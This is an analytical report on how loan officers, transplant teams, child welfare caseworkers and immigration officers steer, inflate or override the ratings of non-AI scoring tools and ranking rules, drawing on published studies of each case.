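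Credit officers reversed about one in eight of the notches that loan officers had added. They mainly reversed open overrides and made no clear correction for generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this. Those who had completed more than 22 ratings, the median, inflated scores mainly through the answers, while newer ones relied more on overrides. An override left a written reason for the reviewer to examine, whereas a generous answer about a firm's management looked like any other opinion and was harder to challenge.

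Brown and colleagues think that loan officers raised their ratings because they expected the reviewer to reduce them. Economic theory predicts this when one person depends for information on another who wants a different outcome. Consistent with this, the officers did not change how they rated clients after a credit officer had corrected them, which suggests that the correction did not surprise them.

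The evidence that the review caused the inflation is weaker. Three of the banks required approval for at least 90 percent of ratings and two for almost none, so most of the comparison is between banks, which may have differed in other ways. Only one bank had many ratings that required approval and many that didn't. The difference at that bank was close to the full-sample result before the researchers adjusted for officers' experience and gender. After the adjustment, it was about half as large as in the full sample and too uncertain to rule out zero. More and less experienced officers there handled different kinds of cases, which makes the effect of review hard to isolate.

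The inflated ratings were partly justified. At the two banks for which the researchers had default records, clients whom loan officers had upgraded were less likely to default than others with similar accounts. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, each extra notch was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower, against an average of 12.5 percent. The pattern was similar when a credit officer had to approve the rating, but the credit officers' own corrections did not predict default.

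The opposite happened with consumer loans, where the added changes were associated with more defaults. The Swiss officers were giving opinions about firms they dealt with, and apparently knew something that the accounts did not show. The officers at the European bank were changing figures such as a customer's debts, and had no special insight to justify a different number. Still, the Swiss result shows only that officers gave larger upgrades to better clients, and they could still have rated everyone too generously.

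A second reviewer can also improve lending. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed about 76,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank where loan officers had incentives based on loan volume and risk managers received a fixed salary. Applications above a certain level of risk needed a risk manager's approval. Berg compared loans on either side of that level and found that the risk managers' involvement reduced defaults by more than half. Officers might have changed their entries to avoid a review, so he repeated the comparison using the data they first entered and found a similar result.

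The reviewers in the two studies had different powers. The Swiss credit officers adjusted a rating that helped set the terms of a loan. The risk managers received the customer's income statement and the property appraisal, and could refuse the mortgage. They refused about one in five of the applications they reviewed. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, but the application included no money for that work. The loan officer had reason to overlook the cost, but the risk manager would not lose a bonus by rejecting the loan.

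## Heart transplant teams and the urgency ranking

A heart transplant doctor in the United States can move a patient up the waiting list by choosing a different treatment, because the list ranks patients partly by the treatment they receive. Unlike the loan officers, who got their result by entering false figures, the doctor can do this without falsifying anything.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the American waiting lists, and transplant hospitals must use its ranking. A hospital enters each patient's measurements and treatment, and fixed rules turn them into an urgency level called a status. The rules use no AI or prediction. When a donor heart becomes available, software sorts the compatible candidates, mainly by status and distance from the donor. A team that thinks the rules understate its patient's urgency can request an exception. The team that supplies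 the data for the ranking is also best placed to notice when the ranking is wrong.

### Six levels in place of three

Until October 2018 the list had three levels, and the top one mixed patients with very different prospects. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that death rates among top-level candidates ranged from 4.8 percent for those with an infected implanted pump to 35.7 percent for those on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. OPTN replaced the three levels with six that were closely tied to treatment. The table gives examples for the four most urgent levels, from James and Smith and a MyLVAD presentation for patients.

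| Status | Examples of qualifying treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO |
| 2 | A balloon pump, or a small pump threaded in through a blood vessel |
| 3 | High-dose inotropes (drugs that help the heart pump) with continuous monitoring |
| 4 | Inotropes without that monitoring, or a stable implanted pump that lets the patient live at home |

An intra-aortic balloon pump is a catheter in the body's main artery with a balloon that inflates and deflates to help the heart push blood. Suppose a woman with a failing heart is in intensive care on high-dose inotropes, which puts her at Status 3. If her doctor inserts a balloon pump, she can move up to Status 2. The rules limit the doctor's choice by also requiring measurements that show cardiogenic shock, a state in which the heart pumps too little blood for the other organs. One threshold is a systolic blood pressure below 90. But James and Smith note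 that for some patients who meet the thresholds, the choice between a pump and high-dose drugs may be arbitrary or subjective.

In 2016, people commenting on the draft policy warned OPTN that hospitals would insert balloon pumps to gain a higher status for their patients, according to Carmack's (2023) briefing for OPTN's board, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*. The committee in charge tightened the criteria but kept the pump at Status 2, because patients with pumps were then dying on the list about as often as others at that level. Four months before the change, OPTN's ethics committee warned in *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* that doctors could raise a patient's priority with treatment the patient did not need.

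### Balloon pumps and exceptions after the change

Balloon pumps became much more common after the change. Merlo, Bensimhon and colleagues (2024), in *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival*, analysed national registry data on 16,696 people who received a heart alone between 2015 and 2021. The share who had a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7 to 28 percent. Carmack reports a rise from 13 to nearly 40 percent for a different group and period.

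These figures probably overstate how far doctors changed their treatment. If the rules give patients with pumps priority for hearts, those patients will make up more of the recipients even if no doctor changes treatment. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by looking at treatment when patients joined the list. The study compared 1,606 patients listed between December 2017 and April 2018 with 1,567 listed in the same months a year later, and worked out which status the earlier patients would have had under the new rules. Use of balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points and exception requests by 12, while use of low-dose inotropes fell by 18. The share of candidates at Status 2 was 14 points higher than expected. The rise in pumps is much smaller on this measure, although it covers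 only the first few months and misses pumps inserted after listing.

OPTN had hoped that six levels would reduce the need for exceptions, but hospitals still requested at least one for 11,508 of the 30,369 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025 (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*).

### Escalated treatment or sicker patients

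One explanation is that teams escalated treatment to raise their patients' rank. The other is that the new rules directed hearts to sicker patients, as OPTN intended, while better devices kept more of those patients alive until a heart arrived. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need hospitals or patients with no higher rank to gain, or a measure of illness that does not depend on the doctor's choice of treatment.

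Varshney and colleagues compared patients with cardiogenic shock in cardiac intensive care units at US transplant centres with those in other units. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, the share who received a temporary device at transplant centres rose from 25.4 to 42.6 percent in the year after the change, while in other units it stayed at about 24 percent. If better technology had caused the rise, it should have appeared in both groups. The other units had only 136 admissions across the two periods. Transplant centres may also have started to receive sicker patients, but their increase remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

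Balloon pumps offer little medical benefit to some patients, including people with unusually stiff or thick heart muscle and people born with heart defects. In *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues (2021) found that balloon pump use more than doubled among transplant recipients in all three groups. In the group with stiff hearts, use at the time of listing also rose, from 5.5 to 14.8 percent, and the order in which patients received hearts cannot explain that increase. Chouairi and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be the higher status a pump brings, and it is hard to think of a medical reason.

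The best evidence against widespread escalation comes from the patients with pumps. If doctors had begun inserting pumps in healthier people, the average pump patient should have looked healthier after 2018. James and Smith describe a study by Huckaby and colleagues that found these patients had similar characteristics before and after the change, and they take this as reassurance about gaming. But a registry holds limited clinical detail, so it may miss a modest shift.

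However, Carmack reports that three years into the new system, candidates who qualified for Status 2 with a balloon pump were dying on the waiting list at a rate closer to that of Status 3. They may have been less ill than their rank implied, or the pumps may have been working. OPTN also checked 2,206 of these listings for evidence that the team had first tried inotropes at the level required for Status 3. Depending on the data source, 65 to 83 percent showed none. The rules did not require teams to try these drugs first, so some may have done so without recording it, and others may have had good reasons to go straight to a pump.

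More recently, hospitals have been shifting from balloon pumps to the Impella, a small pump that doctors thread into the heart. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices* (2026) compared 5,325 transplants and found that the share of recipients with balloon pumps fell from 37.8 percent in 2019 to 23.5 percent in 2024, while the share with an Impella rose from 4.2 to 35.3 percent. This shift is consistent with improving technology, since the Impella gives more support, but also with escalation, since both devices can qualify a patient for Status 2.

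The studies make it likely that some teams escalated treatment to raise a patient's rank, but they do not show how many did. A rule that took effect on 17 September 2025 may provide a better test. Except in emergencies, it requires teams to show that inotropes failed before they use either device to qualify a patient for Status 2 (OPTN, 2025). If device use drops sharply and deaths on the waiting list do not rise, many of the earlier devices were probably unnecessary. The result may be hard to interpret, because the committee expected exception requests to rise at first.

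### Survival after three years

*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared urgent candidates who joined the list between July 2014 and July 2018 with those who joined between January 2019 and January 2023, excluding anyone who had been on ECMO. Three years after the transplant, 86 percent of the earlier recipients and 85 percent of the later ones were alive, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of candidates who died or became too ill while waiting fell from 19 to 7 percent, and the median wait fell from 71 to 19 days.

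These results are good news for patients, and they make it unlikely that the policy seriously harmed the people who received hearts. They don't show why doctors used more pumps, because they could come from either sicker patients getting better care or healthier patients getting pumps they didn't need. Healthier patients would also be less likely to die waiting and more likely to do well afterwards.

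White and colleagues describe the later patients as sicker, but much of their evidence is that more of these patients had balloon pumps and inotropes, the treatments in dispute. Other signs of illness changed little or improved. At listing, median cardiac output was the same in both periods, and the share of patients on ventilators fell from 7 to 2 percent. The comparison is also not adjusted for differences between the two groups, and more donor hearts became available in the later period.

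### Exceptions that took effect before review

An exception request resembles an override, but a regional board must approve it. The patient gets the higher status as soon as the team applies, and the board reviews the request later. Ahn and colleagues found that requests took a median of three days just to reach the boards. By then, 3,007 of the 11,508 patients had received a heart. The boards later denied the requests of 174 of them.

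Of those 174 patients, 86 had received hearts at Status 2. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 67 of the 86 would have been at Status 4 or 6 without the exception. The estimate assumes that the patients' doctors would not have taken new measurements or changed the treatment if they had known the board would refuse.

Boards approved 96.9 percent of all requests, which could reflect weak review or teams applying mostly for patients who deserve an exception. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, checked this with a 50-point score that predicts death on the waiting list, mainly from blood tests. The score counts ECMO and some surgical devices but not balloon pumps. At Status 2, 41 percent of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19 percent of those who met the standard criteria. Many exceptions therefore seem to have gone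 to patients who were less ill than their rank implied. But most patients with exceptions scored above 40, and at Statuses 3 and 4 they generally had higher scores than patients without exceptions.

Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, also found lower death rates among patients with exceptions at Statuses 1 and 2. But they judged the placements roughly right, because those rates were still far higher than at less urgent statuses.

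### The German liver scandal

In Germany, doctors raised their patients' rank by reporting false data. The country allocates livers largely by MELD score, which uses three blood values to estimate a patient's risk of dying soon. One is creatinine, a sign of how well the kidneys work. The score includes 9.57 times the natural logarithm of the creatinine value, which is capped at 4 milligrams per decilitre, and the rules assign that maximum to anyone on regular dialysis. If a patient's true value is 1, a false report of dialysis adds about 13 points on a scale that runs from 6 to 40.

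In 2012 the public learned that staff at Göttingen University Hospital had reported dialysis that never took place. A commission of the German Medical Association, the hospitals and the health insurers then audited all 24 of Germany's liver transplant programmes for 2010 and 2011. It found serious breaches at four, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster. Besides inventing dialysis, hospitals had listed patients with alcohol-related liver disease who had not completed the required six months without drinking.

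Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with 11 counts of attempted manslaughter, arguing that he had endangered the patients whom his own patients overtook on the waiting list. They also charged him with three counts of causing death by bodily injury, over transplants they considered unjustified. The regional court acquitted him in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The judges did not find that he had intended to kill or injure anyone on the list, and false reporting of this kind was not a specific crime when he did it. Parliament made it one in 2013, with a penalty of up to two years in prison.

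An auditor could expose the German entries by looking for the dialysis sessions in the hospital's files. The same check would not catch an American team that had inserted an unnecessary balloon pump, because the pump really is in the patient. The team has steered the ranking by changing the facts it is based on, so the order of the list can be wrong even when every entry is true. A nurse who scans a copied wristband, by contrast, leaves a false confirmation. Whether the team was steering depends on why it chose the pump, and a doctor may not be sure of her own reasons when both treatments are defensible.

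Doctors would gain less by choosing a particular device if the ranking were based on blood tests, like the score that Fatma and colleagues used. The German case shows that staff can falsify that kind of ranking too, but doing so leaves evidence that an auditor could find.

### Who bears the cost

Exceptions mainly harm the patients who wait longer because someone else has moved ahead of them. Ahn and colleagues could trace the offers for 163 of the hearts that went to patients whose exceptions the boards later denied. Those patients had moved ahead of 11,374 other candidates, of whom 163, by coincidence the same number, died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. With only 163 hearts, most of the candidates would have kept waiting anyway, so the exceptions did not cause all of those deaths, and nobody can say which of the patients who died would have lived without them.

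Patients with stable implanted pumps have also become less likely to receive a heart soon. James and Smith cite a study in which the share who received one within 14 months of getting such a pump fell from 34.8 to 18.6 percent under the new system. OPTN intended much of that drop because these patients can usually wait safely. But when a patient is given an unnecessary balloon pump and listed at Status 2, that patient moves ahead of them, and also ahead of patients whose doctors decline to escalate.

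The patient who moves up can be harmed too. A balloon pump can cause bleeding, infection and damage to the blood supply to a leg, and a patient who would have managed on drugs takes those risks only for a better place in the queue.

In Germany the scandal may have harmed people waiting for any organ. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. The decline had begun before the scandal, so lost trust probably explains only part of it.

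## Caseworkers and child welfare scores

Child welfare agencies protect children from abuse and neglect, and many use a scoring tool at some stage of the work. Caseworkers mostly enter judgements, such as how badly a child is coping, and a reviewer often has little to compare these judgements with. By contrast, an auditor can check whether a transplant team inserted a balloon pump. None of the tools discussed here is a language model.

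### Ratings that set foster parents' pay

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two years of research at a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers interviewed 20 employees. The law required staff to enter data into the state's scoring tools and use the results.

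One of these tools uses the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a form with 104 items. Its designers meant the form to help the people around a child share information and plan care. The tool now also uses the ratings to determine which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home the child needs (from 1 to 5), and how much the state pays the foster parents.

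A caseworker fills in the form within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. She asks the foster parents how the child has behaved over the past 30 days and rates each item. Higher needs lead to a higher level of home, and both the needs and the level raise the payment.

Suppose a girl who used to wake screaming most nights now sleeps well because her foster parents have taken her to therapy every week. An honest new rating would lower her recorded needs, which would lower their pay. One supervisor complained that devoted foster parents were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

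Saxena and Guha report that caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to keep the payments up. The agency was short of good foster homes, and children who move repeatedly find it hard to form lasting relationships, so staff wanted to keep the foster parents they had. They also thought the basic rate was too low. Foster parents added to the pressure, and a supervisor described some who had received 1,500 dollars for one child and demanded the same for the next, whatever that child's needs. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the ratings without attracting attention.

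Staff also steered the tool's placement recommendations. When it recommended a residential care centre and none had a free bed, staff changed the ratings and placed the child in a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped to help.

Other changes are easier to defend. A consultant described a child who becomes seriously ill around the holidays every year and needs full-time care, so one foster parent has to stop working. The form covers only the past 30 days, so staff raise the ratings in advance. These ratings are inaccurate when entered, but they may predict the child's upcoming needs better than accurate ones would.

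The supervisors and consultants who described these practices knew about them, so the steering was hidden mainly from the state, which required the tool and paid the foster parents. "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," one programme director said, arguing that the tool is a form of policy and that staff exist to interpret policy. Lipsky makes a similar point about front-line workers, but it is a weak defence if the state does not know how staff are interpreting the policy.

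Because of the inflated ratings, some children went to therapy they did not need, at the expense of an underfunded system, and their records no longer showed how they were doing. The agency's data specialists pointed to several cases in which the payments had kept rising, although policymakers had expected costs to fall as good care reduced children's needs.

Staff do not always have a reason to give high scores. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which therapists using CANS found more mental health needs than caseworkers did. The therapists were paid to treat the needs they found, while the caseworkers had to arrange the appointments. The therapists' medical training may also have helped them notice more needs.

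The Wisconsin study is good evidence that staff changed ratings and of their reasons, but it does not report how many ratings they changed. Only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, the staff who deal directly with families, and most of the rest supervised or advised them. Counting the false ratings would be difficult because foster parents supply much of the information and gain from a higher rating.

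Caseworkers may steer a score because it is binding, even when no payment depends on it. UConn's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes a study in which Bosk and Feely compared two states that used the same checklist to rate a family's risk. In one, the legislature had made the checklist mandatory, and workers said they could not base decisions on anything else. Some raised or lowered scores to get the outcome they thought was right. In the other state, workers completed the checklist but mostly relied on their own judgement and their supervisors' advice. This fits the idea that staff steer when they cannot disagree openly, although the two states may differ in many other ways.

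### Risk ratings and case notes in Washington

Caseworkers who adjust a rating may contradict it in their own notes. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, looked for such contradictions in 2,000 cases from Washington state. Caseworkers there rated families on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model and also wrote notes about them. An earlier research project had converted the notes into numbers, so they could be compared with the ratings.

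The table shows how often the notes and the form conflicted on some of the items that appeared in both. The middle column covers cases with a risk in the notes and gives the share in which the form recorded none. The right-hand column covers cases with no risk in the notes and gives the share in which the form recorded a moderate or higher risk.

| Item | Risk in notes, none on form | No risk in notes, moderate or higher on form |
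|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | Not given |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Medical evidence of injury | 9.5% | Not given |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

Steering could explain some of these conflicts. An overall rating of 0 to 2 led to a limited investigation that did not require anyone to meet the child, while 3 to 5 required interviews with the child and the carer. Caseworkers with too many families therefore had a reason to record less risk than they had seen, and those who were worried about a child but doubted that the form would reflect their concern had a reason to record more.

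A caseworker could produce the same conflicts by rushing through the form, or by writing her notes weeks later and misremembering. The family's situation might also have changed between the form and the notes.

The form may be at fault, because its questions did not always cover what the caseworker was writing about. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a child who has suffered sexual abuse but whose parent is now protecting them. The caseworker could truthfully record a high risk on the form and no continuing danger in her notes. The last row of the table may have a similar explanation, since a toddler cannot protect herself even in a safe home.

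For these reasons, Saxena and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as a measure of the form's accuracy. The percentages do not measure steering either. Better evidence of steering would be a cluster of conflicts just below an overall rating of 3, where a small change spared the caseworker a full investigation. Berg and colleagues found a similar pattern around the bank's cut-off, but the Washington comparison did not test for one. Even that test would miss a caseworker who wrote her notes to match the rating.

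Caseworkers could also steer a family's overall risk rating without entering anything false on the form. Two of the strongest predictors of that rating were the parents' cooperation with the agency and the main carer's stress. Caseworkers rated both from their own impressions, and the parents had no say. A caseworker who had quarrelled with a mother could sincerely rate her as uncooperative and so raise the family's risk rating.

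### Scores drawn from existing records

Many newer tools require much less input from caseworkers. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, explain that predictive risk models take most of their data from records agencies already hold about a family. The person who answers the call enters only basic details, which leaves less room for subjective claims and mistakes. (Vaithianathan has helped develop such tools.) Earlier caseworkers may have put misleading entries into those records. Staff handling a new report cannot easily change the score, but they can still choose when to rely on it.

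In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. The meetings, which the county had filmed, covered 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score from 1 to 20, a statistical prediction of the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to discuss the report first, then look at the score and take it into account.

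When the score agreed with the team's view, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers found no case where anyone questioned such a score. The teams found middling scores unhelpful, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

The teams looked for faults in the tool when its score conflicted with their judgment. In one case they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19, because the family's problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In another, they attributed a high score to a parent's drinking and pointed out that the parents had been sober for two weeks. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one caseworker said of the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both, the team had planned not to investigate until it saw a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the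 other.

This is selective reliance, but much of it was reasonable. The score took no account of the new report, so if a child had just come to school with an injury, the caseworkers had important information that the score left out. But they mentioned this defect only when the score disagreed with the team, which is harder to justify because the score had the same defect when it agreed.

The caseworkers explained their reasons aloud on camera and none of them tried to change a score, so they were not steering in any strict sense. Selective reliance does more damage when someone cites a score in the file as independent support for a decision. A reader who sees "low risk score" beside a decision not to investigate may think the score helped the team decide, even though the team would have dismissed a high one.

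The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and caseworkers may behave differently once they are used to it. They also knew that researchers would study the recordings. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between the scores and the teams' decisions, but the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States. The county's software could display the child welfare score at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones, so they could compare meetings with and without access to it. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports. It also moved some of the families they did investigate to a less intrusive process. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and its influence faded over time. Staff may have come to trust the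 score less, or may have returned to their old routines.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The Douglas County teams usually had a view of the case because they had read the file. Relying on a score because it fits a stereotype is more troubling. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this selective adherence and for automation bias in the experiments on teachers described earlier. They did not find automation bias. When a prediction contradicted other evidence, participants were no more inclined to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert.

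The researchers found selective adherence in one experiment but not in the later one with civil servants, and they attribute the difference to the childcare benefits scandal. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out that the earlier result was due to chance.

Researchers need different evidence to detect the two kinds of selective reliance. Transcripts like those from Douglas County can show staff defending a conclusion they have already reached. A stereotype is unlikely to come up in discussion, so researchers have to compare how staff treat similar cases from different groups.

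### When the scores were wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child abuse hotline staff protected children from a faulty tool because they were free to disregard its scores. In August 2016 the county began giving these staff, known as call screeners, a statistical score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score predicted whether a child would be reported again or removed from home. If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

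The software sometimes read information in a family's records as zero, so it could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. The screeners could still look up the correct records themselves.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have produced, and found that screeners did not follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, screeners were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they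 saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

The investigations suggest these were good decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15 percent of the rest. This is not a fully independent check, because the social workers could have been reacting to the same family histories as the screeners.

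Screeners seem to have used the score while continuing to read the records. Before the county introduced the tool, they chose to investigate 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent, so they had not ignored the tool altogether. If they had, they might have got these cases right without noticing that anything was wrong.

Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of the cases it labelled mandatory by mistake. The label therefore probably led to some investigations that families should not have faced. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged screeners from closing such cases, and they may also have feared leaving a child in danger.

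De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that learning the job before the tool arrived might have helped the screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova tested a version of this idea and found that screeners who had worked there before the tool chose to investigate more often than newer ones and followed the score less closely. But they found no evidence that experience made screeners better at compensating for the fault. This is mildly reassuring about new staff, who have never worked without a score.

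The county could also see when screeners disagreed with the tool, because it had a record of both the unaltered score and their decision. In Wisconsin, staff who disagreed with the tool changed the ratings it relied on. If the state later found a fault in the CANS calculation, it could not easily tell which results the fault had distorted and which ones staff had already altered.

### Whether staff judgement narrows racial gaps

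American agencies investigate Black families at higher rates than white ones, and critics worry that scores based on past records will preserve the difference. Staff could use their discretion to reduce it, but prejudice could also lead them to widen it.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had made the decisions alone. Among children whose cases were open to judgement, 67.9 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who used the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

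Some of that difference arises because the researchers assumed that every high-scoring case would be investigated under the tool, which is more cases than the screeners took on. But the gap was also smaller in relative terms under the screeners. Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16 percent more likely under the screeners.

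Screeners mostly kept the tool from widening an existing racial gap, which does not mean that they became fairer when they had it. Before the tool arrived, they had investigated 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The comparison also does not show whether the screeners or the tool made better decisions. The tool was more accurate in the researchers' first analysis, but the result reversed after the county supplied corrected data.

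Other studies of the same county are more favourable to the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan cite work by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, case openings and removals from home. Cheng and Chouldechova found that Black children faced more investigations than white children at most scores, but that other features of the cases, including exposure to the fault, accounted for the difference. Whether this shows that the screeners acted fairly depends partly on those features, because if reporters or earlier caseworkers treated Black families more harshly, adjusting for what they recorded would hide some of the unfairness.

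The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in another Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For about half of the families, teams could choose to consult a risk score like Douglas County's, and they recorded looking at it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available. Children in the families with available scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

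Teams with the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores than teams without it, and the researchers could not detect a resulting increase in harm. Using the tool seems to have corrected errors in the staff's decisions. But fewer than 4 percent of the children in the trial were Black, so the finding needs confirmation. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if decisions had followed the score alone, which the law did not allow them to test. They concluded that the teams' judgement had probably spared Hispanic and low-income children some of the extra investigations that the tool would have caused.

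Human judgement can also widen racial gaps. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a tool recommended release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges rejected that recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population were also more likely to follow the tool's advice to release low-risk defendants. As a result, racial gaps grew even though the tool recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants.

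## Immigration officers and the detention risk tool

An organisation may change a tool if its staff openly reject the tool's advice often enough. This happened at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people the government wants to deport. In 2012 ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, which uses points and fixed rules to recommend whether to hold someone while their case is pending. By early 2013, officers had to run it for almost every adult they took into custody, roughly 400,000 people a year.

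The Obama administration wanted ICE to detain fewer people who were neither dangerous nor likely to abscond. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, describe the risk tool as a nudge. Officers could still detain someone the tool recommended releasing, but they had to write down why they disagreed.

### How the tool reached a recommendation

Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed ICE's unpublished scoring rules from documents obtained through a lawsuit. The officer first recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness. The software then checked whether the law required detention. Next it added up points for danger to the public, based mostly on criminal records, and for flight risk, based mostly on the officer's interview. A recent conviction raised the danger score, while a settled address or a spouse with US citizenship lowered the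 flight-risk score.

The software rated each of the two scores low, medium or high and combined the ratings. The table shows the original recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. Bond is a payment that lets someone leave detention.

| Flight risk | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond allowed |
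| Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond allowed |
| High | Detain, bond allowed | Detain, bond allowed | Detain, bond allowed |

The tool could also recommend detention without bond for people whom the law required ICE to detain. By December 2013, it recommended release in only 0.6 percent of cases, according to a government report described in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

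The officer recorded whether she agreed with the tool's recommendation and explained any disagreement. A supervisor then made the final decision and had to give reasons for departing from the recommendation. When the tool left the decision to the supervisor, the supervisor could detain the person without giving a reason, because there was no recommendation to depart from.

The officer's decision often stood. A detained person could ask an immigration judge to reconsider it, but many had no lawyer to help, and judges had refused bond in about 54 percent of these hearings since 2001.

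### Which ratings officers rejected

Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Under a version from around the 2012 election, officers disagreed with the tool in 32.6 percent of the cases it rated low danger and 17.8 percent of those it rated high danger. Under the version ICE was using before the 2016 election, they disagreed in 20.3 percent of low-danger cases and 1.7 percent of high-danger ones.

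Koulish and Calvo attribute part of this gap to what they call punitive bias. They used a statistical method to separate the part of the gap explained by measured features of the cases and offices from the part left unexplained. The unexplained part made up about a third of the gap in the earlier version and just over half in the later one. Officers knew things about people that the data left out, so the unexplained part is not a direct measure of bias. ICE acknowledged that the tool ignored some relevant facts, such as threats to national security.

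Disagreement in a low-danger case also does not always mean that the officer wanted detention. The early versions recommended detaining people with a low danger rating and a high flight risk, and an officer might have wanted to release them. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) shows more clearly which way officers disagreed. Before June 2017, they overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain.

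Judges in criminal cases behave differently from ICE officers. In one setting that Hausman cites, judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. Judges are independent, whereas officers answer to supervisors. An officer may also expect more blame for releasing someone who turns out to be dangerous than for detaining someone harmless.

Politics may have mattered too. As the 2016 election approached, the overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4 to almost 14 percent, although the tool's rules stayed the same. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on Monday 26 September. Officers disagreed in 26 percent of low-danger cases over the six weeks around that date, but in 43.5 percent that Tuesday and 53.1 percent that Wednesday. The jump was brief, and the endorsement's estimated effect on the gap is only just distinguishable from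 chance.

### How overrides became new rules

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. ICE had told them that the tool did not replace local policy, so they had some reason to think headquarters wanted these overrides.

The most common cause was expedited removal, a procedure that lets officers deport some people without a hearing. The law requires ICE to detain people in this procedure, but the tool was recommending bond for them. Supervisors' overrides exposed the fault, and ICE had corrected the tool's rules by August 2013.

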